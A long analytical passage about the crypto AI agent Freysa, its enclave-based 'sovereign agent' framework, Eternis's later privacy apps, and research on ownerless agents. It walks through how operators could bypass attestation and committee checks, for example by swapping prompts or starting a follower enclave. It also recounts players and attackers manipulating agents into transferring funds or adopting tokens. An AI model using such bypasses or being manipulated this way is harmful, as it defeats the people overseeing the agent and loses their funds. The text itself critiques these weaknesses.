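Eternis had a political argument for its work as well as a commercial one. On its recruitment page, *Open Roles*, the company warned that power over AGI and resources was consolidating "into the hands of a few". It proposed a future in which billions of digital twins, each representing a person, would govern powerful AI systems with access to capital. Trezor's text similarly describes the team's mission as building systems that let all humans govern and co-own AI resources.

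Sharing control among all humans requires some way to tell humans from bots and to detect when one person has many accounts. Freysa's *Esper*, a browser tool, was an early attempt that let users prove facts about their online accounts, such as how many followers they had on X or whether they paid for ChatGPT. One check looked for an X subscription from before the release of GPT-4, probably because an older account is less likely to belong to a capable bot. The checks favour people who are active online or pay for subscriptions, so they are far from covering everyone.

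Eternis also argued that "Agents with resources will exist" and that people would need ways to govern them. If so, it is better to find their weaknesses in a public game than in a bank. This is the strongest part of Eternis's case, and Act I supports it. The players knew the rules and risked modest sums, and afterwards anyone could study the message that had beaten the agent. In December, The Block raised concerns that such games might encourage people to exploit AI systems. Freysa replied that showing how humans behave towards AI in adversarial settings would help both sides. However, Freysa's organisers withheld the model's name, which made the public test less useful.

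The two aims conflict if "sovereign" means beyond all human control, because people cannot collectively govern an agent that none of them can change. The aims are compatible if it means beyond the control of any one person or company, so that a group can correct the agent but no single member can. onchainlu's account of the update committee fits this second meaning, which is easier to defend but much less dramatic. Under that meaning, the agent's independence depends on who sits on the committee and whether they are independent of Eternis.

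Under the project's plans for FAI, holders would gain influence over Freysa's decisions "as autonomy increases", according to Coinranking. If votes were proportional to holdings, as they usually are in token governance, someone who spent $1,000 in the first minutes would have as much say as thousands of later buyers. That would spread control beyond Eternis, but mainly to people who bought early or could afford to buy a lot.

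## The enclave software released for sovereign agents: what it guaranteed and what it left open

The update committee was part of an enclave design that the project also released to other developers as the Sovereign Agent Framework. OpenSea's token description describes Freysa as "built upon" this framework, with agents that have "exclusive control over their private keys". In July 2025 npm, the JavaScript package registry, listed version 1.0.1 of the framework's command-line tool as five months old and a companion package as four months old. The project therefore published these versions in about February and March 2025, some three months after Act I, so the first game cannot have run on them.

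### Building an agent with the package

Freysa's guide to the package starts with an ordinary program the developer has already written. The developer bundles it into a container image, a file holding the program and everything it needs to run, and uploads the image to an online registry. They then put the image's address and the program's start command into a template.

The developer then rents a machine from Amazon with at least four processors and turns on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the enclave. The machine the guide recommends has no graphics processor, so a capable language model has to run somewhere else. The developer builds the enclave image, a single large file, on the rented machine and starts it. They remain the machine's administrator and can stop the enclave with one command.

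The developer fills in a settings file. Such files usually hold access keys for outside services, like the language model provider. One command copies the settings into config.json, which the enclave software uses.

The guide has no step that creates a wallet key. If the developer's program generates one inside the enclave, nobody outside knows it, but a developer who puts a private key in the settings file, as crypto programs often require, still has a copy of it and of every service password in the file. TEE_HEE's program changed its passwords after the handover, but the guide includes no similar step.

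### How a Nitro enclave shows which code it is running

The rented machine is called the host. When the developer starts an enclave, Amazon's hypervisor (the software that divides a physical computer into isolated virtual ones) gives it some of the host's memory and processors. Turnkey, which runs its key-management software in such enclaves, explains in *Verifiable Foundations* (2025) that the enclave has no disk or network connection of its own. Its only link is to the host, and it loses everything in its memory when it restarts.

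As the enclave starts, the Nitro system computes several hashes and stores them in numbered registers called PCRs. PCR0 covers the whole enclave image, PCR1 the operating-system kernel and startup files, and PCR2 the application. PCR3 identifies the host's permissions in Amazon's cloud rather than the code.

The program can then request an attestation document containing these hashes. The document can also include optional fields, such as the enclave's public key, which AWS limits to 1,024 bytes each. A chain of certificates in the document links the key that signed it to Amazon's root certificate, which is valid until October 2049. The checker downloads the root certificate separately and compares its fingerprint with the published one. Anyone who accepts the result is trusting Amazon not to sign false documents, as Turnkey acknowledges.

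The signature shows that a real Nitro enclave has these hashes. To find out what code they correspond to, a checker has to build the image from the published source and compare the hashes. Freysa's *nitriding-agent*, a separate, undated example of an enclave agent, includes instructions for doing this on another rented machine. The instructions are to compare the "second PCR value" with the published code hash, which could mean PCR1 or PCR2. Neither covers the whole image, and an unaltered application can still run on an altered kernel, so a careful checker would compare PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2.

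This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file. The package's template downloads dependencies during the build, so unless the developer has fixed their version numbers, someone who rebuilds it a month later may get newer versions and a different hash. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide on Flashbots' forum, calls traditional reproducible builds "often impractical for complex applications". Even if the hash matches, someone still has to inspect the contents of the image. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, advises builders to check the kernel version, the boot settings and several ready-made programs that end up in the image.

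The settings file makes it harder for outsiders to check the enclave's hash by rebuilding the image. In Freysa's guide, the developer fills in config.json before building the image, which suggests that the file becomes part of it. If so, the hash covers the settings, but outsiders need the file to reproduce the hash, and the developer cannot publish it without revealing the access keys it contains. If the software instead passes the file to the enclave at startup, outsiders can reproduce the hash, but it will be the same whatever the settings are. TEE_HEE had a similar problem, and a zero-knowledge proof solved only part of it.

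Eternis produced a tool for the first half of the check. Lib.rs' *tee-attestation-verifier* (2024) lists its release date as 31 December 2024, and asa93's *Crate tee_attestation_verifier* describes it as work for Eternis. The tool checks Amazon's certificates, rejects expired ones, and compares the hashes with expected values supplied by the user. Its results are therefore only as reliable as the rebuild or published hash those values come from.

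### If nobody compares the hashes

An attestation protects only people who check it or rely on someone who has. Amazon's system will sign a document for any program, even one with a back door. If nobody compares the hashes in that document with those from a build of the published code, the operators can run different code from the start without asking a committee for permission. Outsiders then have no more reason to trust the agent than one on an ordinary server, although the enclave may still protect the operators from hackers.

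One competent person could do the check and publish the result for everybody. But the result would apply to only one running enclave, so somebody would have to repeat the check after each restart or update. The checker would also need to find the wallet's public key or address in the signed document. Otherwise, the operators could show visitors an enclave that passed the rest of the check while a different program controlled the money.

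A checker would also want to rule out debug mode, a test setting in which the host can read what the enclave prints. According to the verification tool's page, all-zero hashes probably indicate this mode. Freysa's guide has the developer read a log on the host after a transfer of secrets, and the sample line in the guide comes from the transfer program. That program may deliberately send its log to the host, or the enclave may be in debug mode. An attestation from the running enclave would show whether it is in debug mode.

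### Updating an agent that is already running

onchainlu describes how Freysa was supposed to change its own code. The project divided the agent's life into periods called epochs. Towards the end of an epoch, the running enclave announced that the deadline was approaching, and committee members submitted proposed changes to a public code repository. At least *m* of the *n* members had to approve a change. The new code then went into a new enclave.

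When an agent's data was transferred between enclaves, the old enclave checked the new one's attestation, and the new one confirmed that the old one had been running authorised code. The old enclave arranged the data in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes whose top hash changes if any part of the data does, so the new enclave could detect tampering in transit. If any check failed, the transfer stopped.

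The released package covers only part of this procedure. In config.json, the developer enters the address of a Safe wallet and a threshold. Safe is a smart-contract wallet that acts only when enough of its owners approve. To update the agent, the developer starts a second enclave as a "follower" and gives it the network address of the first, the "leader". The follower records a successful transfer in its log. Freysa's guide does not mention epochs, so a developer could apparently start a follower on any day if the committee agreed.

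The guide also doesn't explain what the committee signs. Its sample web address leads to Safe's service for collecting signed messages, so the owners probably sign the hash of the new image, and the leader checks for enough signatures before releasing the secrets. If so, approvals are collected off the blockchain and might leave no public record there. *X-Post*, on Flashbots' forum, describes a proposal for managing enclaves that would instead keep a "complete on-chain audit trail of all changes and system states".

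The developer chooses the committee, and nothing in the guide would stop them from entering a wallet that they alone own, with a threshold of one. For a committee of *n* members with a threshold of *m*, any *m* members can rewrite the agent, so a company that holds *m* seats needs nobody else's consent. Any *n* − *m* + 1 members can block every update. If three of five members must approve, it takes three to rewrite the agent and three to block an update. If four of five must approve, two members could block a necessary repair, perhaps by losing their keys.

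The multisig's signers can also change. Safe's *Multisig is the baseline* lists adding and replacing signers as uses of its wallets, and a wallet keeps its address when its signers change. An outsider who checked the signers at launch would therefore have to check again before each update. Turnkey solved a related problem by putting the list of approvers and the threshold in a document whose hash appears in the enclave's attestation, so a checker can see who had to approve the program. Freysa's guide doesn't describe an equivalent way to check the approvers.

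Amazon offers another way to do this, in which its Key Management Service checks the attestation before giving an enclave access to a key. A later post in the same series, Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), warns that connecting to the service creates new opportunities for attack, and that operational risks remain even when the cryptography is correct. This method would also suit a sovereign agent badly, because the operators would administer the Amazon account, and the account's administrator normally decides which enclaves may use the key.

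### Fresh keys or copied secrets

onchainlu writes that each new enclave generated fresh keys and received only the agent's data and memory from the old one. Freysa's guide instead offers a "key-sync" to developers who want to "transfer over their secrets to a new enclave". The two accounts conflict on whether a wallet key survives an update.

The package's instructions and onchainlu's account might both be partly right. A new enclave needs its own temporary key so that the sender can encrypt secrets that only the new enclave can open. Turnkey's enclaves, for example, generate a temporary key first and then receive the permanent one. But onchainlu also says that the fresh keys signed transactions, which a key used only for the transfer would not do. The best reading is that the released package copied secrets, as its instructions state, and that onchainlu was describing either a different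 version that ran Freysa or a design the project had not yet implemented.

Anyone who knew which wallet Freysa used could investigate on the blockchain whether an update passed the old key to the new enclave. An ordinary wallet's address comes from its key, so if the address stayed the same, the new enclave must have received the old key. A smart-contract wallet could complicate the test because it can change its keys without changing its address.

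Copying the wallet keys to each new version of the agent is more convenient, since people can keep paying the same address and contracts that recognise the agent continue to work. But a thief who obtains a key leaked by one version can keep using it under all later versions. If each version creates fresh keys instead, the old key becomes worthless once the agent has moved its money. Even then, the agent would have to copy some secrets, because it cannot invent a new password that an outside service will accept.

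The guide's key-sync instructions also do not include stopping the leader, the old enclave, afterwards. A developer who left it running would have two agents with the same key, both able to spend. If the committee had approved the update because players could trick the old version, that version could go on paying out, and someone who checked only the new enclave would see nothing wrong.

### What became of the four powers

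The table assumes the best use the package allows, in which the program made its own wallet key inside the enclave, the developer published the code, and somebody compared the hashes.

| Power | What the operators lose | What they keep | Who else could use the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the money | Copying the wallet key from the host | Any key or password they supplied themselves | Enough committee members, by approving code that pays them |
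| Change behaviour | Editing the running program | Possibly the settings; the account with the model company | Enough committee members; the model company |
| Filter messages | Rewriting messages whose encryption ends inside the enclave | Dropping or delaying any message | Amazon; the model company, for requests sent to it |
| Shut it down | Nothing | Stopping the enclave or the rented machine | Amazon; the model company, by refusing service |

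The enclave makes the biggest difference in the first row. During Act I, an operator could probably have copied the payout key in seconds. With an enclave running honest code, an operator would need the committee's approval. But the committee can approve any code, including code that prints the key, so its members have at least as much power over the money as the operators had before. The improvement is that a group has to cooperate, and how much that helps depends on who belongs to it.

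Passwords supplied by the developer are a weaker point. Anyone who knows the password to the agent's social media account can post as the agent, whatever the enclave does. Whoever holds its account with a model company can also close that account, which would cut the agent off from the model.

In *nitriding-agent*, all the agent's traffic between the enclave and the internet passes through a proxy program on the host. If the encryption ends inside the enclave, the host cannot read or alter messages, but it can still refuse to deliver them. The package's sample calls use unencrypted HTTP, which is normal for testing whether a server is running, but a developer who accepted players' messages this way would let the host rewrite them.

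The host can also interfere with payments. According to onchainlu, Freysa's enclave only signed transactions, while software outside it connected to the blockchain and broadcast them, so an operator could have held back a payment that the agent had approved. In *nitriding-agent*, the caller supplies the address of the server that connects the program to the blockchain, so a dishonest caller could choose a server that gave false information.

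The language model runs outside the enclave as well. *nitriding-agent* sends its prompts to OpenRouter, the company that also relayed TEE_HEE's prompts. *nitriding-agent* signs each answer together with the prompt and the model's name. The signature shows that the enclave received that answer to that prompt, but not that the named model wrote it.

If the wallet key existed only in one enclave's memory, shutting down that enclave would erase the key, and nobody could ever move the funds. The operators could not steal the money this way, but the ability to make it unrecoverable would give them some leverage over people waiting to be paid. An ordinary hardware failure would also erase the key. Turnkey protects against this loss by splitting its main key into encrypted shares held by several people. Enough of them together can restore the key in a new enclave. Freysa's guide describes no such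 backup, and key-sync needs a leader enclave that is still running.

### Getting an agent to stop refusing transfers

Suppose the operators have used the package to build an agent like the one in Act I. The agent generated its own wallet key, and its system prompt forbids it to pay anyone. Now the operators want it to start approving transfers.

The operators can no longer use the two easiest methods from Act I. They can't edit the prompt between messages if it is part of the measured program, and they can't copy the key and sign a payment themselves. They could still ask the committee to approve a more generous prompt. Independent members would know about the change beforehand, and anyone comparing hashes could find out afterwards. If the operators held enough committee seats, only the people comparing hashes could expose them.

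The operators might bypass the committee if the program reads its prompt from the settings file and the hash does not cover that file. They could start a follower with the same code and a different prompt. Its hash would match the leader's, so the leader might send it the wallet key without a new vote. Rebuilding the code would also produce the same hash. Players might notice only that the agent had become easier to persuade, and they could attribute that to luck or a better message.

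An agent built like *nitriding-agent* would be easier for its operators to control. The builder writes an operator's address into the program before launch, and whoever holds the matching key can change certain variables while the enclave is running, without changing the hash. The operator can make a variable permanent and public, or leave it changeable and hidden. Outsiders could reasonably insist that anything important be both permanent and public.

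In that design, the caller sends the system prompt and the list of tools to the enclave with every request, so the server that passes on players' messages could send a different prompt. The enclave signs the prompt along with the answer, but players would see the substitution only if they received the whole signed record rather than just the answer on a website.

The operators may not need the model's approval to make a payment. *nitriding-agent* includes a separate request for signing payments. The caller gives a recipient and an amount, and the enclave returns a signed transaction. The published example contains no password, operator's signature or decision by a model. The code may check the caller in a way the instructions omit, and the sample payments are on a test network. As described, though, anyone who could send this request could spend the agent's money, even though "no one but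 the agent" has the private key. The payment would be visible on the blockchain but would look the same as one the model had approved.

The agent's behavior could also change if the company that provides its model replaced it with a less cautious one under the same name. The operators would need the company's help or luck, but the enclave's hash would not change in either case. The instructions for *nitriding-agent* do not explain who chooses the model, though a switch to a model with a different name would appear in the signed record.

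Finally, the operators could win the game without altering the agent, by sending a rehearsed message from an anonymous wallet, as they could have done in Act I. Comparing hashes would not expose this, because the agent would be running the published code and the message would have persuaded it. An enclave does not make a language model harder to fool, and here its attestation would make the operators' win look more legitimate.

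### Who was on Freysa's committee, and who checked

The members of Freysa's committee are unknown. onchainlu gives the committee's size and threshold only as the letters *n* and *m*, and names no members. Freysa's guide leaves the wallet address blank for other developers to fill in, and its sample configuration points to Sepolia, an Ethereum test network whose coins have no value. If the operators had published the address of Freysa's own committee wallet, anyone could have looked up its threshold and owners' addresses on the blockchain, though linking those addresses to people might still have been difficult.

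It is therefore unclear whether anyone outside Eternis sat on the committee. onchainlu describes the procedure in general terms, without mentioning a particular update, date or vote, so the committee may not have approved anything by February 2025, and may only have been a plan. A committee of Eternis employees would have protected Freysa from one rogue employee, but not from the company.

The operators do not appear to have published an attestation for the live agent that outsiders could check. *nitriding-agent* explains how to verify one, but gives neither an expected hash nor a public address for requesting an attestation document. Its sample requests go to the reader's own machine. onchainlu, who wrote that the creators could not manipulate Freysa, did not describe testing that claim on the running agent. The operators may have had a verification page that has since disappeared, or someone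 may have checked the attestation without writing about it, but there is no known report of either.

The project did provide checks for other software, including the verification page for Freysa's images. In Freysa's *Esper*, the browser extension includes code that verifies the attestation of the enclave it relies on, so users do not have to. Freysa's *Cryptographic Attestation*, for a later product called Enchanted, gives a live address for requesting a signed document and explains where to find the expected hashes. The team therefore knew how to make an enclave checkable. To do the same for the agent it advertised as sovereign, it would have needed to publish a similar address, the expected hashes and the committee's wallet, none of which would have revealed a secret.

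## What became of Freysa and the idea of an ownerless agent, 2025 to 2026

After Act IV, Freysa's team moved from games to consumer software. In late August or early September 2025 it released Enchanted, a phone app for private conversations with language models. The app reused the enclaves and attestations from the sovereign-agent work, but the team did not present it as independent of its makers. Bankless, which had covered the last game as a contest among AI agents, now called Freysa an "experimental AI organization".

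### Enchanted and Silo

Enchanted offered open models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which run only on their owners' servers. The open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, ran inside enclaves. An enclave could not hide a user's question from the companies that owned the closed models, so Freysa's team trained small language models to rewrite the question first. The small model replaced identifying details, such as job titles and bank accounts, with stand-ins that preserved the meaning. The closed model answered the rewritten question, and the small model restored the original details in the answer. The app also disguised where queries came from, so that one person's questions seemed to come from many people.

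The team explained in *Anonymizer SLM series* (2025), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that model companies can log what users send them or lose it in a breach, and that a few companies holding everybody's personal data gain a great deal of control. According to Bankless, the small models scored up to 9.55 out of 10 for anonymisation, against 9.77 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. The Bankless reviewer still thought a model company might work out the original text from the team's example queries, because they were clearly related. The team conceded that unusual phrasing could identify a user.

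By early 2026 Eternis was selling Silo, which offers the same two routes and is probably Enchanted's successor or its new name. Eternis Labs' *Silo*, the app's page in Apple's App Store, lists a price of $19.99 a month and includes the promise "We can't see or store your data." In a product thread that the crypto exchange OKX reposted, the words "Nobody can see your data, even Silo" apply to open models running in enclaves. For closed models such as GPT-5.2 Pro, the only promise is to pool queries and hide personal details, so OpenAI still receives the rewritten question.

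Subscribers can pay through Apple or Stripe, in the privacy-focused cryptocurrency Zcash, or at a discount in FAI. The discount gave the token a commercial use, which it had mostly lacked in early 2025. The thread also advertises the Silo Box, a home computer with 288 GB of graphics memory that can run large models without the cloud. Its buyer would hold all four powers over whatever runs on it, so an agent running on it would be far from ownerless.

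### What an Enchanted user could check

Enchanted sent requests to outside AI companies through a proxy, a program that relays messages. In the program's README, *Enchanted TEE Proxy*, EternisAI says the proxy runs in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and promises that sensitive data never leaves the enclave. That can't be literally true, because the proxy has to forward requests, so EternisAI presumably meant that the host never sees them unencrypted.

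A user first requests a signed attestation document and checks it like any other from Amazon. Its "user data" field names the proxy's container image and version, such as sha-74827c3, which identifies one saved state of the source code. Following EternisAI's guide, the user then passes the image name and version to cosign, an open-source tool for checking who built and signed an image. The user also specifies the code repository, its build script, and the address that identifies GitHub's automated build service. If cosign accepts the image, GitHub's service built it with that script from that version of the code. The signature also goes into a public log, which makes it harder to secretly produce a special build for one victim.

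These build records remove the most awkward step in checking the agent package, which was rebuilding the image and hoping for an identical hash. GitHub now attests to where the image came from. But verifying the image with cosign does not show that the enclave is running it. The program inside the enclave fills in the user-data field itself, and Amazon signs whatever is there, so a malicious program could name a legitimate image. The user therefore also has to compare the enclave's measured hashes with the ones expected for that build.

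Eternis also wrote *attestation-server*, a general tool that runs beside a program in an enclave and lets a remote user check the program's identity, its code and the encryption of the connection in a single request. Without the encryption check, an operator could show the user a genuine enclave's attestation while a different machine read the messages.

A user who passes every check still relies on several parties:

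- Amazon, which builds the enclaves and signs the documents
- GitHub, which runs the builds and vouches for them
- whoever has searched the source code for back doors
- the companies behind the closed models, which receive the rewritten questions
- Eternis, which supplies the app

Few people will ever run cosign by hand, so the app has to do the checking for them, and a dishonest app could skip it. AWS tells developers that any non-Amazon service has to build its own attestation checks.

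### Reading a conversation and controlling an agent

The earlier claim was that Freysa's makers could not control it. Silo's promise is only that Eternis cannot read a customer's conversations, so Eternis can rewrite Silo's software, withdraw a model, refuse a customer or close the service without breaking that promise.

That makes the promise much easier to keep through updates. When Eternis changes the software, users can check the new version before sending anything more. Freysa's players had no such choice once their fees were in the pool, because the operators could still change the agent. An agent that holds other people's funds needs limits on its future behaviour, while a private chat service mainly needs to show what it is running now.

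The privacy promise is harder to police in one respect, because a theft from Freysa's pool would have appeared on the public log within seconds, while an operator who reads a conversation leaves nothing for the user to find. Users therefore have to rely more on attestation. But Silo's customers, unlike Freysa's first players, know whom to blame, because Apple lists the seller as Eternis Labs, Inc., and the page links to its terms of use.

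### Whether an agent called Freysa still runs

It is unclear whether any agent called Freysa was still running in 2026. Coinranking's guide lists four products under the name, all of them tools for customers or developers: Silo; ML.INK, for deploying agents; Pantheon, for making AI characters; and Axion, described as "structured intelligence tooling". The guide still describes agents that hold their own keys and sign transactions, but it gives no wallet address for Freysa and no example of a recent decision.

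Freysa has "its own treasury", according to the anonymous description on DEX Screener. The operators could settle whether this is true by publishing the treasury's address and a fresh attestation that an enclave holds the key. Coins at the address would not be enough on their own, because a person could hold the key.

Governance had also changed little. Coinranking's guide still described token holders' influence over decisions as a plan. By 2026 "Freysa" seems to have meant mainly a brand, a token and a family of products, and the company behind them was easier to find than the agent.

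### Physical attacks on enclaves

Silo's privacy and the agent's independence both depend on hardware that keeps its owner out. In 2025, TEE.fail and similar attacks showed that someone with physical access to the machine could get past this protection. Researchers placed a probe between the processor and its memory. The memory encryption always turned the same data into the same ciphertext, and the researchers used the patterns to recover secret keys, including keys that sign attestations. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as outside the protection their enclaves offer.

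The results don't carry over directly to Amazon's design. Amazon signs Nitro attestations with its own keys, so nobody can use a key stolen from an Intel processor to forge one. Amazon's customers have no physical access to the machines they rent, so Freysa's operators could not have attached a probe to theirs. Amazon's staff could reach the hardware, but anyone who accepts a Nitro attestation already trusts Amazon.

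Distrust, a security company, objects to that dependence. It argues that existing enclave systems rely on a single security anchor, so one failure can defeat them, and proposes an operating system that would check several anchors. The objection is sound, although Distrust has a product to promote and its own prototype supports only Amazon's enclaves.

Silo's open models may be more exposed than Enchanted's proxy was. A model as large as Kimi K2.5 needs graphics processors, which Nitro Enclaves do not provide, so Eternis probably runs it in another kind of enclave. The product thread names neither the hardware nor the host. If the 2025 attacks broke that type of hardware, someone with access to the machines could see the data, despite the claim that "even Silo" cannot.

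### Why builders wanted to lock themselves out

Freysa turned to ordinary products, but other builders had practical reasons, beyond marketing, for wanting an ownerless agent. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) draws on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with 13 people who had experience of such agents, and on transcripts of ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit on AI agents. It sorts this material into themes.

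The main reported motive was distrust of people. One developer said buyers trusted an agent with its own keys because no human could "dump" its holdings (sell them all at once and crash the price). The founder of a social app liked that an agent can keep carrying out a policy after the people who wrote it have left. Others wanted evidence that nobody had hijacked the agent they were paying into.

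The interviewees did not agree on what they were building. Several described agents that nobody can edit after launch. A manager at a financial-software company pointed out that the models and the logic connecting them run outside the blockchain, and that the agents mostly act on centralised platforms. Freysa fits the manager's description better. It used the blockchain for payments and had enclaves by February 2025, but other companies supplied its model and hosting and could withdraw them.

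Hu and colleagues describe the resulting problem as a paradox. Users trust the agent because nobody can interfere with it, but its decisions come from a language model that makes mistakes and that strangers can manipulate. Without an off switch, the builder can't stop an agent that misbehaves, but adding one leaves the builder with some of the control that users wanted gone.

Their best example is Spore.fun, a platform on which agents issue tokens and create new agents. Attackers there flooded one agent's social media feed until it treated somebody else's token as its own. A developer said the team had added an automatic off switch that stops any agent whose market value falls for two weeks. This is a poor test of harm, because an agent committing a successful fraud could maintain its value and keep running.

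Hu and colleagues' comparison of agent types says decentralised agents have no off switch by default, but some of their interviewees were less sure. An on-chain game developer said most agents collapse when somebody cuts off their data or model access. Another developer, whose team controlled whether its agent kept running, concluded that "legally we remain responsible for whatever it does."

The sample is small, and the researchers found most of it through personal contacts, so it is better evidence about builders than about users. A player deciding whether to pay Freysa $20 may have cared little about who held the keys.

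### How independent Freysa was

Hu and Rong, two of the same researchers, later tried to measure what the interviewees had argued about. Their 2026 paper is conceptual and reports no new data. In it, they ask who can decisively step in when a system has to stop or change, and they use "sovereignty" to mean that, in practice, no one party can end the system's operation.

They trace an agent's dependence through six layers: cables and data centres, internet protocols, the blockchain, networks of independently owned computers, enclaves, and the agent's own software. Each layer can add protection, but a failure in any of them can still affect the agent. They call the overall resistance "infrastructural hardness". It is higher when the agent runs on many dispersed machines, has exclusive control of its keys and has money to keep running. It also rises when changes require shared decisions and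 when nobody can alter the code. An agent on a central cloud has low hardness, however sophisticated its model.

Hu and Rong write that Freysa's decisions about the prize pool were binding and that humans "could not override" them except by persuading it. They call this sovereignty limited in scope but real within that scope. The evidence from Act I suggests otherwise. The game probably ran on an ordinary server, and the operators' payout key could have released the pool without any decision by the model. Even with an enclave, Amazon could have stopped the machine. By the paper's test, Freysa belongs at the low end of the scale. Hu and Rong seem to have accepted the rules of the game as a description of who held power.

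Their account of Spore.fun raises a similar doubt. They place it near the maximum because, they say, even its developers cannot terminate its agents, but the earlier interviews describe a server that stops the agents. Both can be true if the server follows an automatic rule that no developer can trigger. But somebody wrote that rule, and a user would need to know whether that person can still change it.

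Qu and colleagues rank agents by what they can do for themselves. At Level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and money. At Level 2, the agent controls its own funds, and its expected income covers its running costs. At Level 3, it can also copy itself faster than others take the copies down. At Level 4, it can rewrite its own strategies and code to adapt to new conditions.

Act I shows why covering costs is not enough. If the model read 50,000 tokens before each of its 482 replies, it read about 24 million in all. Even at $15 per million tokens, a high price in late 2024, that would have cost about $360. The share of fees set aside for future games came to about $8,000, so the game probably earned many times what it cost to run. But people received that money and paid the bills, while Freysa, a Level 1 agent, could only approve or reject a transfer. Its income also stopped when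 the game did, and nothing indicates that an agent receives Silo's subscription payments.

The enclave design moved Freysa part of the way to Level 2, because an agent that generates its own key can hold money. Freysa still relied on model access that people paid for. The package could copy an agent's secrets to a second enclave, but a developer had to start that enclave and the committee had to approve it, whereas Level 3 requires the agent to do this alone.

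| Study | What it measures | Freysa in Act I | Freysa's enclave design | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Centralised or decentralised control | Centralised, apart from payments | Mixed | Inference |
| Hu and Rong | Resistance to interruption | Sovereign over the prize pool only | Low, on Amazon's cloud | Named by the researchers for the game; inference for the enclave design |
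| Qu and colleagues | Ability to sustain itself, Levels 1 to 4 | Level 1 | Level 1, with part of Level 2 | Inference |

Qu and colleagues expect developers to keep moving up these levels because independence protects an agent's income from account bans and policy changes. They mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, but acknowledge that nobody has shown that such earnings last in a real market. Eternis is one case against their expectation. It had publicity, enclave software and a $30 million funding round, and it put its effort into products it runs and charges for. A company with investors may have more to gain from customers than from software it can't direct. This applies less to anonymous hobbyists, whom Qu and colleagues also have in mind.

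### Commitment and repair

The best argument for giving up control is that it reassures players in a way that an operator's promise not to empty the prize pool cannot. The benefit grows with the money involved and with the temptation to cheat. Hu and colleagues' interviewees mostly had in mind investment funds, public grants and votes in online organisations, where a corrupt insider can do more damage than a rigged puzzle.

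The same lock also prevents anyone from repairing the agent. After message 482, Freysa's operators could start a new game with different rules and apparently stronger safeguards. If Freysa had been guarding a permanent fund with a steady income, and its makers had locked themselves out, the next player could have sent a version of the same message and taken whatever had come in since. Language models have become better at refusing such requests, but no recent test supports leaving one in charge of a large fund with no way to correct it.

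A second problem is that there may be nobody to hold responsible for the harm. Hu and Rong find that the providers at each of their six layers have a reason to disclaim responsibility. The cable company does not inspect traffic, the blockchain's validators run every valid transaction, and the owner of a machine can't see into the enclave on it. They conclude that a regulator may have nobody to order to act. That conclusion is too strong for most existing agents, because a host that cannot read an enclave can still switch it off when a court identifies the machine. The argument is much stronger for an agent that can move between hosts in many countries. Freysa never reached that stage, and Eternis, Amazon and its model provider were all companies that a court could find.

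Qu and colleagues suggest giving such agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine them, freeze their funds or require them to carry insurance. They would also keep the people who deploy or profit from an agent liable, since builders might otherwise use it to avoid liability. But nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the protocol level, so a court could freeze the money only if the builders had provided a way to do it before launch.

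Builders can provide a way to stop an agent without taking back every power over it. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees proposed that a group of key holders should approve upgrades and be able to freeze an agent. A group that could only pause payments, and not approve upgrades, would have no direct way to profit, unlike Freysa's committee, but it could still hold the money hostage. A prize-pool contract could deal with that by automatically refunding players if a pause lasted longer than a fixed period, and players could read that rule before paying.
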